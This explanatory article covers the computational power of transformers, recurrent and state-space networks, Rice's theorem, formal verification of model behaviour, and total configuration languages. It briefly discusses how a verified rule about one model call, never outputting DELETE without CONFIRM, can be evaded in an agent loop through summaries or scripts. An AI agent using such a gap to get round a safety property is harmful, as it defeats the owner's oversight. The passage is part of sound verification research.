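# Neural sequence models restricted below Turing completeness: lost expressive power and gains in verifiability

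## Sequence models, computability and the verification question

A sequence model is a neural network that reads a sequence of symbols, called tokens, and outputs either a label for the whole sequence or the next token. Tokens may be words, fragments of words or single characters. The large language models behind chatbots are sequence models, and so are many spam filters. In the theory of computation, such a network is a machine that processes strings. Theorists can therefore ask which problems it can solve and what they can prove about its behaviour, as they have done for other machines since the 1930s.

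Some sequence models are Turing-complete, meaning that they can in principle carry out any computation a computer can, given enough steps and memory. Rice's theorem, published in 1953, rules out any general method of checking what such models will do. Other sequence models are weaker, sometimes by design but more often as a side effect of making them quick to train. The designers of certain configuration and build languages made a similar trade for ordinary programs, giving up some computing power so that every program is sure to terminate. Researchers now ask whether neural networks gain a comparable benefit from being weaker, and what abilities they lose.

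Suppose a model manages someone's files, and the owner wants a guarantee that it never outputs DELETE unless CONFIRM appeared earlier. The rule is simple, but whether anyone can prove that a given network obeys it depends on what kind of machine the network is.

### How three architectures process a sequence

Nearly all current large language models are transformers. On the description in Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, a survey of the theory, a transformer first turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) by adding a vector for the token itself to a vector for its position. The whole row of vectors then passes through a fixed number of layers, and each layer has two parts. In the attention part, every position *i* computes a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ, by multiplying its current vector by learned matrices. The layer scores each query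 against each key, converts the scores into weights that sum to one, and takes the weighted average of the values:

sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d  αᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ)  yᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ

Here *d* is the length of the key vectors, and the middle formula is the softmax function. Each layer runs several such attention heads in parallel and adds their results to its input vectors. The layer also contains a small feed-forward network, which transforms the vector at each position separately. The model's output depends only on the last layer's vector at the final position. A classifier converts this vector into a probability and accepts the input if the probability is at least one half, while a language model converts it into the next token. In a language model, each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. Theorists often replace softmax with hard attention, which puts all the weight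 on the highest-scoring position or spreads it evenly over the positions that tie for highest. Hard attention is easier to analyse, but practitioners rarely use it.

A layer processes all positions in parallel, so the number of sequential steps equals the number of layers, regardless of input length.

A recurrent network works the other way round. It takes one token at a time and carries a hidden state, a vector of fixed size, from each token to the next:

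hₜ = tanh(W hₜ₋₁ + U xₜ + b)

In this formula, xₜ is the vector for the *t*-th token, W, U and b are learned, and tanh maps every number to a value between −1 and 1. The output depends on the latest state. The network performs *n* successive steps of computation on an input of *n* tokens, but everything it retains from earlier tokens must fit into h.

State-space models also carry a state of fixed size, but they update it linearly:

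hₜ = Aₜ hₜ₋₁ + Bₜ xₜ  yₜ = Cₜ hₜ

The update is linear, and the non-linear operations sit between the layers. Some state-space models use the same matrices at every step, while in others, such as the Mamba family, the matrices vary with the current token. Two linear updates in a row amount to a single linear update, so a computer can combine the updates in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and process *n* updates in about log *n* rounds. This makes state-space models much faster to train on long inputs than recurrent networks, but it also limits what they can compute.

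The three architectures can follow the DELETE rule in different ways. In a recurrent network, one number in the hidden state can jump close to 1 at the first CONFIRM and stay there. In a state-space model, one number can count the CONFIRMs so far, and the next non-linear part can test whether the count is above zero. A transformer doesn't need to store such a flag, because an attention head can give a high score to any earlier CONFIRM in the text. An engineer could set the weights by hand to make each model follow the rule, but that doesn't show that training would find such weights or that anyone could recognize them by inspection.

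Chain of thought is text that a transformer writes and reads back before it answers. The model produces a token, appends it to the input, and runs again on the longer string. Each additional token requires another pass through the layers, and each pass can build on the results of earlier ones. A model with 50 layers that writes 1,000 tokens before answering can perform about 50,000 layer computations in succession instead of 50. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that transformers with chain of thought are strictly more powerful than those without it, and that they can simulate any Turing machine if the length of the text is unlimited and suitable assumptions hold about attention and precision.

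### Turing machines, halting and Rice's theorem

A Turing machine is a deliberately primitive computer. It has a finite number of internal states and an endless tape divided into squares that hold one symbol each. At every step it reads the symbol under its head. Based on that symbol and the current state, a finite table of rules determines what to write, whether to move left or right, and which state comes next. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Turing Machines* gives an example with two states. The machine writes 0 in one state and 1 in the other, moving right and switching states after each symbol, so it writes 0101… without ever stopping.

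Most computer scientists accept the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a Turing machine can compute anything that any mechanical procedure can. A Turing machine has unlimited memory and time, which no real computer has, so if it cannot solve a problem in general, no computer that anyone could build can either. Alan Turing also showed how to construct a universal machine, which reads the rule table of any other Turing machine from its tape and simulates that machine. A system is Turing-complete if it can also simulate any Turing machine.

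The halting problem is to decide, given a program and an input, whether the program eventually stops on that input. No algorithm solves it for all programs. Suppose an algorithm H did. We could then write a program D that takes the text of a program *p* and uses H to check whether *p* stops when given its own text as input. D loops forever if H outputs yes and stops if H outputs no. When D runs on its own text, it stops if H outputs that it doesn't, and loops if H outputs that it stops. H is wrong either way, so H does not exist. Theorists call a problem undecidable when no algorithm always stops with the right answer.

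Turing's 1936 paper shows that it is undecidable whether a given machine will ever print a given symbol. This problem is even closer to the file assistant example, where the symbol would be DELETE.

Rice (1953) generalised these separate results in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*. A property is *behavioural* if it depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs, and *nontrivial* if some programs have it and others do not. Rice's theorem, in its usual modern form, is that no single algorithm decides a nontrivial behavioural property for all programs.

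The proof shows that any checker for such a property could be used to solve the halting problem. Suppose a checker could decide, for every program, whether it obeys the DELETE rule. For any program *a* and input *i*, we can build a program *t* that, on every input, runs *a* on *i*, discards the result, and then outputs DELETE. If *a* never stops on *i*, *t* never outputs anything, so it obeys the rule. If *a* does stop, *t* outputs DELETE even on inputs without CONFIRM, so it breaks the rule. Checking *t* would therefore reveal whether *a* stops on *i*, which no algorithm can do for every *a* and *i*. The same proof works for other properties if we replace "output DELETE" with a program *b*, chosen so that exactly one of *b* and a program that never stops has the property. Then *t* behaves like *b* if *a* stops on *i*, and like a program that never stops if it does not.

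Rice's theorem is narrower than people often assume. It rules out a single method that works for all programs, but somebody may still be able to prove a given program correct. Rice wrote: "Of course there will exist special methods for particular functions." For example, a program whose only instruction is to print "hello" obviously obeys the DELETE rule. The theorem also covers only questions about what a program outputs, not about how it runs. Lecture slides from Harvey Mudd College give the example of whether a machine ever uses more than 500 squares of tape on a given input. This is decidable because the machine has only finitely many configurations within 500 squares, so it must eventually stop, repeat a configuration or go beyond those squares.

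In practice, programmers have mostly avoided the limits of Rice's theorem by knowing what they built. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow makes this point about well-designed programs in *AI and Intro Theory* (2025), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. He contrasts them with neural networks, which people can mostly study only by watching inputs and outputs. A trained network has no author who could explain why a given weight has its value.

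The proof needs a program *t* that can run an arbitrary program *a* inside itself. In a language too weak to express *t*, the proof fails and a general checker may exist, which is the hope behind restricting a model. But ruling out endless loops is not enough. Rice showed in the same paper that his result about sets still holds when only functions that always halt may list their members. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, proved an undecidability result for transformers without chain of thought, which halt on every input.

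### A scale of computational power

Theorists divide models of computation weaker than a Turing machine into classes, some defined by limits on time or memory and others by circuits. A circuit is a network of logic gates without loops. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. A circuit has a fixed number of input wires, so a circuit class provides one circuit for each input length *n*, and a single simple procedure must generate them all. Kolaitis and Sengupta argue that circuits fit transformers better than the older classification by grammars, because a transformer is also a fixed stack of parallel stages. "Polynomial" means bounded by a fixed power of the input length, such as *n*² or *n*³.

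| Class | What defines it | Example problem |
|---|---|---|
| Star-free | Definable in linear temporal logic: order and "has happened before", but no counting modulo a number | Does every DELETE have a CONFIRM before it? |
| Regular | A machine with finitely many states and no tape | Is the number of CONFIRMs even? |
| TC0 | Polynomial-size circuits of constant depth, with majority gates | Are there more 1s than 0s? |
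| NC1 | Circuits of logarithmic depth, with two-input gates | Is a logical formula true, given the truth value of each variable? |
| P | Polynomial time | What does a given circuit output on a given input? |
| NP | Polynomial time to check a proposed solution | Does any choice of truth values make a formula true? |
| PSPACE | Polynomial memory | Does any string satisfy a given temporal-logic formula? |
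| NEXPTIME | Exponential time to check a proposed solution, which may itself be exponentially long | Can tiles of given types, with matching edges, cover an N × N square, where N is written in binary? |
| EXPSPACE | Exponential memory | Do two search patterns match the same strings, if the patterns may use a "repeat twice" operator? |

These classes may not all be nested. TC0 contains problems that no finite-state machine can solve, such as comparing the number of 1s with the number of 0s, but some regular problems lie outside TC0 unless TC0 equals NC1. From TC0 to EXPSPACE, each class contains the one before it, though many of them may turn out to be equal. Kolaitis and Sengupta noted in August 2026 that nobody knows whether TC0 differs from P. Fortnow (2026), *OpenAI Math Collection*, lists 40 families of results in theoretical computer science that OpenAI's models had produced by 7 October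 2026, and none of them separates the two. So a claim that a model confined to TC0 "cannot" solve some problem in P usually depends on an unproved assumption. Among the larger classes, NEXPTIME is known to be strictly larger than NP, and EXPSPACE strictly larger than PSPACE.

The classes have two uses. They can measure what a model can compute, in which case the input is the string the model reads, or how much computation it takes to verify the model, in which case the input is a description of the model. Star-free languages, TC0 and their neighbours appear mostly in the first role, and NP and the classes below it in the table mostly in the second. A problem is *hard* for a class if every problem in the class translates into it efficiently, and *complete* if it also belongs to the class. A verification problem that is hard for NEXPTIME provably has no polynomial-time algorithm. For an NP-complete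 problem this is only a conjecture, since P versus NP was still open on 3 December 2026, according to Fortnow's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026).

This kind of hardness concerns the worst case. In a post on teaching theory, Fortnow mentions good tools that solve many practical instances of NP-complete problems, and recommends trying other approaches when a problem is NP-complete, not giving up. Until October 2026, many researchers assumed that 3-SAT, the standard NP-complete problem about satisfying a logical formula, takes time 2^(cn) in the worst case for some constant *c* > 0, where *n* is the number of variables. OpenAI then refuted this with an algorithm whose exponent grows slightly more slowly than *n*, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains. The new running time is still far from polynomial.

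### Verification as the search for a violating input

To verify a model is to prove that it has a stated property. The exact statement of the property is the specification, and a program can only work with a specification in a formal language. For the file assistant, let DELETE mean that the model outputs that token (a user who merely types the word does not count), and let CONFIRM mean that the token appears from any source. In linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about order in time, the rule is

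G (DELETE → O CONFIRM)

where G stands for "at every point" and O for "at this point or some earlier one". An equivalent formula looks forward instead of back: (¬DELETE) W CONFIRM, with W for "weak until". It means that no DELETE occurs until a CONFIRM does, and that if no CONFIRM ever comes, no DELETE ever comes either. Neither formula distinguishes a CONFIRM from the user and a CONFIRM that the model wrote itself. An owner who cares about the difference needs two symbols.

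A finite automaton with three states can monitor the same rule. It starts in *waiting* and moves with each token:

| State | On CONFIRM | On DELETE | On any other token |
|---|---|---|---|
| waiting | confirmed | violated | waiting |
| confirmed | confirmed | confirmed | confirmed |
| violated | violated | violated | violated |

The assistant obeys the rule if no input ever drives the monitor into *violated*. The verifier can therefore look for a counterexample, and the proof consists in showing that there is none. The first violation always has the same form: some text without a CONFIRM, after which the model outputs DELETE. Define, then, a recogniser that accepts a text exactly when the text contains no CONFIRM and the model's next token after it is DELETE. If users can supply any text they like, the rule holds just in case this recogniser accepts nothing. (If part of the text can come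 only from the model, the test is a little too strict, since some of the texts it considers may never arise.)

The emptiness problem is to decide whether a given machine accepts any input. Sälzer and colleagues study this problem for transformers, calling it satisfiability, and treat it as the baseline for nearly every nontrivial verification task. One of their examples is a model that should accept a message only if a proper value follows each key. The verifier looks for an accepted message in which some key lacks its value. In another example, a spam filter should reject every message that contains a certain set of suspicious words, and verifying this means showing that the filter accepts no message containing all of them.

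The reduction also runs in the opposite direction. Given any recogniser whose alphabet lacks CONFIRM, we can relabel its "accept" as DELETE and its "reject" as some harmless token. The relabelled model breaks the DELETE rule exactly when the original accepts at least one input. A method that could check even this one simple rule for every model in a class would therefore solve the emptiness problem for that class. If emptiness is undecidable or takes a great deal of computation, the same is true of checking the rule.

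Emptiness is easy to check for some machines. If the assistant were a finite automaton with 1,000 states, it and the monitor would have at most 3,000 combined states, and a computer could trace all the paths from the starting state in a moment. A transformer does not come with such a list of states and transitions.

A verifier is *sound* if it never certifies a model that violates the property, and *complete* if it certifies every model that satisfies it. Either is trivial to achieve alone, because a verifier that certifies nothing is sound and one that certifies everything is complete. The goal is an automatic method that is sound, complete and guaranteed to stop. No such method exists when the problem is undecidable, so one of these requirements must be dropped. This is usually completeness, which means the verifier sometimes fails to certify a safe model. Sälzer and colleagues found in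 2024 that the existing methods for verifying safety properties of transformers were all incomplete.

A proof also needs a definition of "outputs". Many deployed language models pick the next token at random, in proportion to the computed probabilities. Softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so a model that samples from the whole vocabulary can break almost any rule containing the word "never". A proof must therefore assume that the system always takes the most probable token or discards unlikely tokens before sampling, or the property must instead limit the probability of DELETE.

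How hard the search is depends on which inputs it must cover. A single input requires almost no search, because one can run the model and check its output. A transformer without chain of thought finishes in time roughly proportional to the square of the input length. A model with no limit on its output length might never finish, so the halting problem applies again.

Verification over all inputs up to some length *n* is decidable, because there are finitely many inputs and an algorithm can try each in turn. Such a search is little help in practice, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about 10⁴⁷ inputs of length ten.

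When the property has to hold for inputs of every length, checking cases one by one can find a violation if one exists, but can never prove that there is none. A proof has to use the model's structure, and this is where undecidability can be an obstacle. The question matters in practice even though real models have a bounded context window. Kolaitis and Sengupta mention 256,000 tokens as an example, and the number of inputs that fit into such a window has more than a million digits. Verifying the model on all of them still requires a structural argument, and one that works for every length may well be easier to find than one tied to 256,000 tokens.

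## When a neural sequence model is Turing-complete

Turing completeness is a property of a class of models rather than of a single trained network. Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, a paper on how language models manage their context, call a class Turing-complete if, for every function a Turing machine can compute, some member computes it. Each member must then accept inputs of any length, which no deployed model does. The claim that recurrent networks or transformers are Turing-complete therefore concerns idealised versions of them. Whether it is true depends on numerical precision, the number of computing steps, memory size, and access to tools or storage outside the model.

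### A stack in the digits of one number

*On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets* (Siegelmann and Sontag, 1992) gives the classic construction, which uses a recurrent network. It relies on an old trick of splitting a Turing machine's tape at the head and treating the halves as two stacks. A stack is a pile of symbols that can be changed only at the top, by pushing a symbol on or popping one off. When the head moves one square to the right, the machine pops a symbol from the right-hand stack and pushes one onto the left-hand stack. A network can therefore simulate any Turing machine if it can operate two stacks and keep track of which of finitely many states it is in.

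The network keeps each stack in the activation of a single neuron, as a fraction in base 4. The digit 1 stands for the symbol 0, the digit 3 stands for the symbol 1, and the top of the stack comes first after the point. The number 0 represents an empty stack. The neurons apply a function σ that leaves numbers between 0 and 1 unchanged, turns anything below 0 into 0 and anything above 1 into 1. If *q* is the value of a stack and *I* is a symbol, the operations are:

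| Operation | Formula |
|---|---|
| Push *I* | *q* becomes *q*/4 + *I*/2 + 1/4 |
| Pop *I* | *q* becomes 4*q* − 2*I* − 1 |
| Read the top symbol | σ(4*q* − 2) |
| Test whether the stack holds anything | σ(4*q*), which is 1 if it does and 0 if it is empty |

For example, a stack with 1 on top and 0 beneath it has digits 3 and 1, so *q* = 3/4 + 1/16 = 13/16. Pushing a 0 gives 13/64 + 1/4 = 29/64, whose base-4 digits are 1, 3, 1, with the old digits moved one place to the right. The top symbol is now σ(4 × 29/64 − 2) = σ(−3/16) = 0. Popping that 0 gives 4 × 29/64 − 1 = 13/16, the original value.

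With only the digits 1 and 3 in base 4, a stack's value is below 1/2 when 0 is on top and at least 3/4 when 1 is on top. This gap lets a single neuron tell the two cases apart. Ordinary binary digits would not work, because 0.0111… and 0.1 are the same number in binary, and a tiny change in *q* could flip the first digit.

Siegelmann and Sontag's construction uses four network steps for each step of the Turing machine, plus some time to read the input, and 1,058 neurons are enough for a universal machine. The simulation requires unlimited precision because every push adds two binary digits to *q*. A 32-bit fraction has room for 16 symbols, so on the seventeenth push rounding destroys the symbol at the bottom of the stack. If the neurons output only 0 or 1, the network can simulate only finite automata. Weights that are arbitrary real numbers, with infinitely many digits, would let networks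 compute functions that no Turing machine can compute, so the theorem allows only fractions as weights.

The network must also keep running after the last input symbol for as long as the simulated machine runs, whereas in ordinary use a recurrent network takes one step per token. *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* (2021) lists this requirement among the caveats to the theorem.

Siegelmann and Sontag noted a consequence for verification, which is that no algorithm can decide, for every such network, whether a given neuron ever takes the value 0. The question is decidable for neurons with hard thresholds, and they thought it was probably decidable for purely linear neurons too, although σ is in a sense a mixture of the two.

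Later work uses a much smaller network. For any Turing machine, Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, construct a network with only four neurons per layer that simulates the machine by running repeatedly on its own output. They then ask whether any starting point in one box-shaped region ever leads to a point in another. Practical verifiers answer questions of this form, but almost no point in a box encodes a tape. The network therefore uses the fourth number it outputs to signal errors. This number rises above zero and stays there once the simulation reads an invalid digit.

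The question's difficulty depends on whether repetitions are limited and how the limit is written. If the limit is written as a row of tally marks, it cannot be much larger than the length of the problem, and the question is NP-complete. If it is written in binary, where 41 digits can express more than a trillion, the question is NEXPTIME-complete. Without a limit, the question is undecidable. Limiting the network's steps makes verification easier, but making the network narrower does not.

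### Transformers that write out their computation

*On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures* (Pérez, Marinković and Barceló, 2019) shows that a transformer can simulate a Turing machine by using its growing sequence of outputs as memory, since it has no hidden state in which to keep a stack. The transformer outputs one vector for each step of the Turing machine, recording the machine's state and the symbol under its head, but never stores the tape itself. To compute the next vector, the first decoder layer applies the rule table to find the new state, the symbol to write and the direction of movement. The second layer adds up all the moves so far to find the head's current position. The third finds the last step at which the head was on that square and copies the symbol the machine wrote there.

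Suppose the machine writes 1 on square 5, moves right, writes 0 on square 6 and moves left. The moves sum to zero, so the head is back on square 5. The machine last visited that square two steps ago, when it wrote 1, so it now reads 1. If it has never visited a square, it reads a blank there.

One encoder layer, which reads the input, and three decoder layers are enough to simulate any Turing machine. The length of the vectors depends on the machine's states and symbols, not on the input. But the construction needs a different code for every position, so it too requires unlimited precision. With fixed precision there are only finitely many codes, and combining them with the symbols only gives a larger finite alphabet. Pérez and colleagues prove that their transformer then gives the same output for any two inputs that contain the same coded symbols in the same proportions, so it is not Turing-complete.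 *Big Bird* (2020), which extends the construction to transformers whose tokens attend to only some of the others, calls the assumption of arbitrary precision unrealistic but necessary.

In a language model, chain of thought can do the job of these output vectors. In Merrill and Sabharwal's *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), the model generates one token for each step of the Turing machine, and each step records a change to the tape. The amount of text then determines what the model can compute. Kolaitis and Sengupta collect the results for precision that grows logarithmically with the input length *n*:

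- With about log *n* tokens, the model stays inside TC0.
- With a number of tokens proportional to *n*, it can solve only problems that a Turing machine solves in time *n*².
- With polynomially many tokens, it can solve exactly the problems in P.
- With no limit on tokens, it can simulate any Turing machine.

Most of these proofs use hard attention. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) proves the corresponding result for softmax. The proof uses C-RASP, a small formal language for counting and comparing tokens that matches a class of transformers. With chain of thought, C-RASP is Turing-complete for inputs that repeat a single symbol. For arbitrary inputs, it also needs relative positional encodings, which give the model the distance between two tokens. Surveys disagree about the precision the result requires. Kolaitis and Sengupta say it is logarithmic,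 while Cui and colleagues say it is unbounded.

Any of these constructions also works for a universal Turing machine, so one fixed set of weights can run any program given in the prompt. Qiu, Xu, Bao and Tong published a Turing-completeness result for prompting in 2025. According to Cui and colleagues, it assumes that the context window grows with the text and the precision grows logarithmically.

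Precision can stay constant if the context window grows instead. Li and Wang's *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (2025) shows that transformers with a constant number of bits and a context window of length *s*(*n*), where *s*(*n*) is at least *n*, can solve exactly the problems that a Turing machine can solve with memory proportional to *s*(*n*). A Turing machine can simulate such a transformer by storing only the latest *s*(*n*) tokens and computing the next one from them. The transformer's simulation of a Turing machine is slow, since a computation of *t* steps takes a number of tokens proportional to *t* × *s*(*n*).

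### Fixed precision and a fixed window

Cui and colleagues reviewed the published proofs that transformers are Turing-complete and checked which resources each proof allows to grow with the input. Except in two papers that change the system around the model, every proof requires a longer context window for longer inputs, and most also require higher precision. In their view, such proofs describe a family of models, one for each input length, like a family of circuits, no single one of which would be called universal.

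This standard is reasonable even though Pérez and colleagues' weights stay the same for every input and a Turing machine also relies on an unlimited tape. The tape lies outside the machine's finite rule table, so engineers can extend it without changing the rules, whereas a model's number format and window are built into the model. Implementing the constructions makes the model's dependence on the length of the computation explicit. In *A PyTorch Library of Turing-Complete Neural Networks* (2026), a construction with a decoder requires the maximum number of steps *T* in advance, and the number of layers and the width of the vectors both grow with log *T*.

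A recurrent network with fixed precision behaves exactly like a finite automaton, as *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) points out. If the hidden state consists of *D* numbers with *k* bits each, there are at most 2^(*kD*) different hidden states. The next state depends only on the current state and the next token, so we can build the automaton by listing all the states and drawing an arrow from each one for each token. Two numbers of three bits give 64 states, and a modest network with 1,000 numbers of 16 bits gives 2^16,000, or about 10^4,816. The emptiness problem is decidable for this larger network, but nobody could trace paths through all of its states.

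Cui and colleagues conclude that a system that runs a fixed-window transformer and summarises old text can also recognise only regular languages, however long it runs. In many coding assistants, the model writes a summary when the window is almost full, and the summary replaces the text it covers. Everything the system retains about the earlier text must then fit into *N* tokens, and a finite vocabulary allows only finitely many such windows.

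A longer window does not make a single model with fixed precision Turing-complete. Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, prove that no such transformer can do arithmetic on expressions of every length, even with chain of thought. Rounding makes the position codes repeat in a cycle and turns very small attention weights into zero. As a result, beyond some length the model can no longer tell apart inputs in the series 1+1, 1+1+1 and so on, although their answers all differ. Li and Wang avoid this problem by letting the window, and with it the model, change with the input length.

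Qiao and colleagues also consider softmax transformers with unlimited precision. If one token other than the last changes in an input of *n* tokens, the output of a model with *L* layers changes by at most

C × (ln *n*)^(*L*−1) / *n*

where C depends only on the model. For two layers, (ln *n*)/*n* falls from about 0.007 at 1,000 tokens to 0.000014 at a million. If one early token decides the answer, the model cannot keep the correct next token ahead of the others by a fixed margin on inputs of every length. The bound depends on attention scores that stay within fixed limits, so that softmax has to spread its weight thinly over a long text. Pérez and colleagues' hard attention escapes it. Whether softmax transformers with unlimited precision are Turing-complete without any condition on the margin or on training is a question that Qiao and colleagues leave open.

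### The objection that every computer is finite

By the same count, no physical computer is Turing-complete. A computer with *M* bits of memory has at most 2^*M* states, so it is a finite automaton, and every question about its outputs is decidable in principle. One might conclude that Rice's theorem is irrelevant to real systems and that it makes no difference whether a model is Turing-complete.

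Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, reply that checking a finite computer would take a much bigger computer, which would in turn need a still bigger one to check it. This overstates the memory required. To find out whether a computer with *M* bits of memory ever stops from a given starting state, a checker can simulate it and count the steps, using about *M* extra bits for the counter, or twice the memory in total. Once the count passes 2^*M*, some state must have occurred twice, so the computer will never stop. The obstacle is time, because the simulation may have to run for about as many steps as there are states, and a single megabit of memory allows 2^1,000,000 states.

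So a restriction helps a verifier if it makes the search shorter, and having finitely many states does not by itself ensure that. A laptop and the three-state monitor for the DELETE rule are both finite automata, but only the monitor has few enough states to list. People prove things about a laptop's programs by reasoning from the code, with arguments that hold for any memory contents and usually for any memory size. The Turing machine is the standard model of that situation. The results of Bournez and colleagues also show that a problem can remain hard after a limit makes it decidable. Their question about reaching a region is undecidable without a limit on steps, and with a limit written in binary it is decidable, but provably not in polynomial time.

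### Loops, storage and tools

A finite model can serve as a Turing machine's rule table if an outer program runs it in a loop and gives it memory to write to.

The outer program can be very simple. In one scheme that Cui and colleagues analyse, the program keeps the text in a queue. At each step, the model reads the first few tokens, and the program deletes the first token and appends the model's output. If the model adds one token per step, the queue never grows longer than the input. The system can then solve exactly the problems that a Turing machine solves with memory proportional to the input length, even if the model reads only two tokens at a time. The queue can grow if the model may add two tokens per step, and Schuurmans and colleagues proved in 2024 that this version is Turing-complete. A transformer can run it only if it can compute the required pairs of tokens.

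In an earlier paper, Schuurmans (2023) gave a language model a memory that it could read and write. According to Cui and colleagues, the paper offers experimental evidence that an existing model can carry out each single-step operation of a Turing-complete language, but does not prove how a transformer does so.

Qiao and colleagues prove a similar result for a design closer to current agents. One transformer decides what to do next, another carries it out, and a memory holds the text. Four simple tools move text between them and check whether to stop. The tools stay the same whichever Turing machine the agent simulates, and each round of the agent's loop performs one step of that machine. Both transformers have a constant number of layers and finite precision. The limits that Qiao and colleagues had proved for a single transformer do not apply to this design, because each call to a model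 handles only a small piece of the computation.

They also compared the two arrangements on 1,300 arithmetic expressions with 1 to 30 operators. The single model had to answer in one response, but could reason in text first. In the agent, one model call chose the next operator, a tool fetched the two numbers beside it, another model call did the calculation, and a tool wrote the result back. At 30 operators, the agent was ahead by 23 percentage points with Llama3.1-8B, 18 with Qwen3-8B and 35 with GLM4.5-air. It sometimes did worse on short expressions, because an error in any of its many calls spoils the answer. Over the whole test, GLM4.5-air's mathematical errors fell from 341 to 126, while failures such as badly formatted or cut-off output rose from 11 to 90. Expressions this short fit easily into a context window, so the experiment measures reliability and cannot test Turing-completeness.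 The results do give developers a practical reason to build such loops, though the models tested were small.

If the outer program can run Python code, the whole system is Turing-complete however limited the model is, as Cui and colleagues note. Melo and colleagues point out that a cap on the number of tokens ensures that each call to a language model ends, but an agent that keeps calling the model may run forever.

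For the file assistant, this means a proof about the model covers a single call. Someone may have proved that the model never outputs DELETE unless CONFIRM is in its window. But in a loop with storage, an unbounded computation may determine what is in the window. A summary, for example, could contain CONFIRM when the user never wrote it. If the assistant can also run scripts, a script can delete files without the model ever outputting DELETE.

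Restricting the model therefore limits the whole system only if the surrounding program is also limited. The first six rows of the table apply to systems with no outside tools and no outside storage except the queue and the summaries.

| Restriction | What it removes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network with fixed precision | The unlimited stack in the digits of a number | A finite automaton with at most 2^(*kD*) states |
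| Recurrent network with one step per token | Computation after the input has ended | As many steps as there are input tokens |
| Transformer without chain of thought | Successive steps beyond the number of layers | Problems in TC0, at logarithmic precision |
| Transformer with a limit on chain of thought | Long computations | At logarithmic precision: TC0 for about log *n* tokens, at most quadratic time for a linear number, P for a polynomial number |
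| Transformer with fixed precision and a fixed window, with summaries of old text | Memory that grows with the input | A finite automaton |
| Transformer with a queue that gains one token for each one it loses | Memory beyond the length of the input | Problems solvable in memory proportional to the input length |
| Limit on the number of rounds in a loop | Endless runs | Certain termination, though verification may still be NP-complete or NEXPTIME-complete |
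| No outer loop, storage or tools | The means of regaining unlimited steps and memory | Whatever the model can compute alone |

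## What programming languages that always terminate give up and gain

A large organisation may have thousands of configuration files, which list programs' settings. Much is repeated between these files, so their owners come to want variables, functions and loops. A file with these features is a program, and it can hang or go wrong like any other. Some language designers have responded by creating total languages, which leave out whatever lets a program run forever, so that every program terminates on every input. Programmers who have used these languages disagree about them.

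### Dhall and Starlark

Gabriella Gonzalez released the configuration language Dhall in 2016. Gonzalez (2020) describes it in the slide deck *Dhall* as JSON (a plain text data format) with functions, types and imports. Dhall began as a test of whether people would tolerate programmable configuration files that were not Turing-complete.

Dhall has no recursion, no `while` loop and no exceptions. To repeat something, the programmer applies a function once for each item in a list, or a number of times that the program must work out before the repetition starts. The following program therefore fails:

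```
let factorial = \(n : Natural) ->
      if Natural/isZero n then 1
      else n * factorial (Natural/subtract 1 n)
in  factorial 5
```

In most languages this code would return 120 after a few calls. Dhall does not let a definition refer to itself, so it rejects `factorial` on the third line as undefined before running anything. Programmers can still compute factorials with the built-in `Natural/fold`, which applies a function *n* times. Dhall also forbids files from importing each other in a circle, which the official tutorial demonstrates with two files that each contain only a reference to the other.

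In Dhall's launch post on the blog Haskell for all, Gonzalez promised that evaluation always ends, programs never crash, and their only side effect is fetching other Dhall expressions from a file or web address. Gonzalez also conceded that someone could write a configuration file that takes longer than the age of the universe to evaluate, though they would be unlikely to do so by accident.

Starlark comes from Google and serves mainly as the language of Bazel, a build tool. A build tool turns source code into finished programs, and it reads files that describe what to build and from what. Google's build files used to be Python. In 2017 the company moved hundreds of thousands of them to Starlark, which kept a similar syntax to make the move manageable, according to VirtusLab's *0.3 Starlark Syntax Basics*. Bazel's *Starlark Language* lists what is missing compared with Python, including recursion,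 `while`, classes, generators and exceptions. A `for` loop remains, but it can only go through a finite sequence. Here is a harmless program that breaks the rules:

```
def countdown(n):
    if n > 0:
        countdown(n - 1)
```

Starlark enforces its ban on recursion only at run time. Google's *Starlark in Go*, the specification of one implementation, says that an error occurs when a function calls itself, so `countdown(0)` runs normally but `countdown(3)` fails. The same implementation has an option that allows recursion, which makes the language Turing-complete. Starlark's designers put less weight on termination than Gonzalez did. An older version of Bazel's page says the language was meant to be small, simple and thread-safe, which means that many parts of a build can use the same data at once without interfering with each other. To allow this, every value becomes immutable once its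 file has finished loading.

Staying below Turing-completeness takes some care. Gwern's *Surprisingly Turing-Complete* lists tools whose configuration or template languages became Turing-complete by accident, including the mail server Sendmail and the wiki software MediaWiki. The database language SQL became Turing-complete in 1999, when a new version let queries refer to themselves.

### How little a total language excludes

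A total language loses much less computing power than one might expect. matklad (2024), in *Primitive Recursive Functions For A Working Programmer*, shows this with a tiny language of functions on whole numbers. It starts from zero, adding one and subtracting one. Programmers can combine functions, and they have a single kind of loop:

LOOP(*start*, *f*, *n*) = *f* applied *n* times to *start*

The number *n* is set before the loop begins, and nothing inside the loop can change it. Adding *y* to *x* means adding one to *x*, *y* times. Multiplication repeats addition, and exponentiation repeats multiplication. matklad then builds comparisons, `if`, division and pairs of numbers, representing the pair (*a*, *b*) as the single number 2^*a* × 3^*b*.

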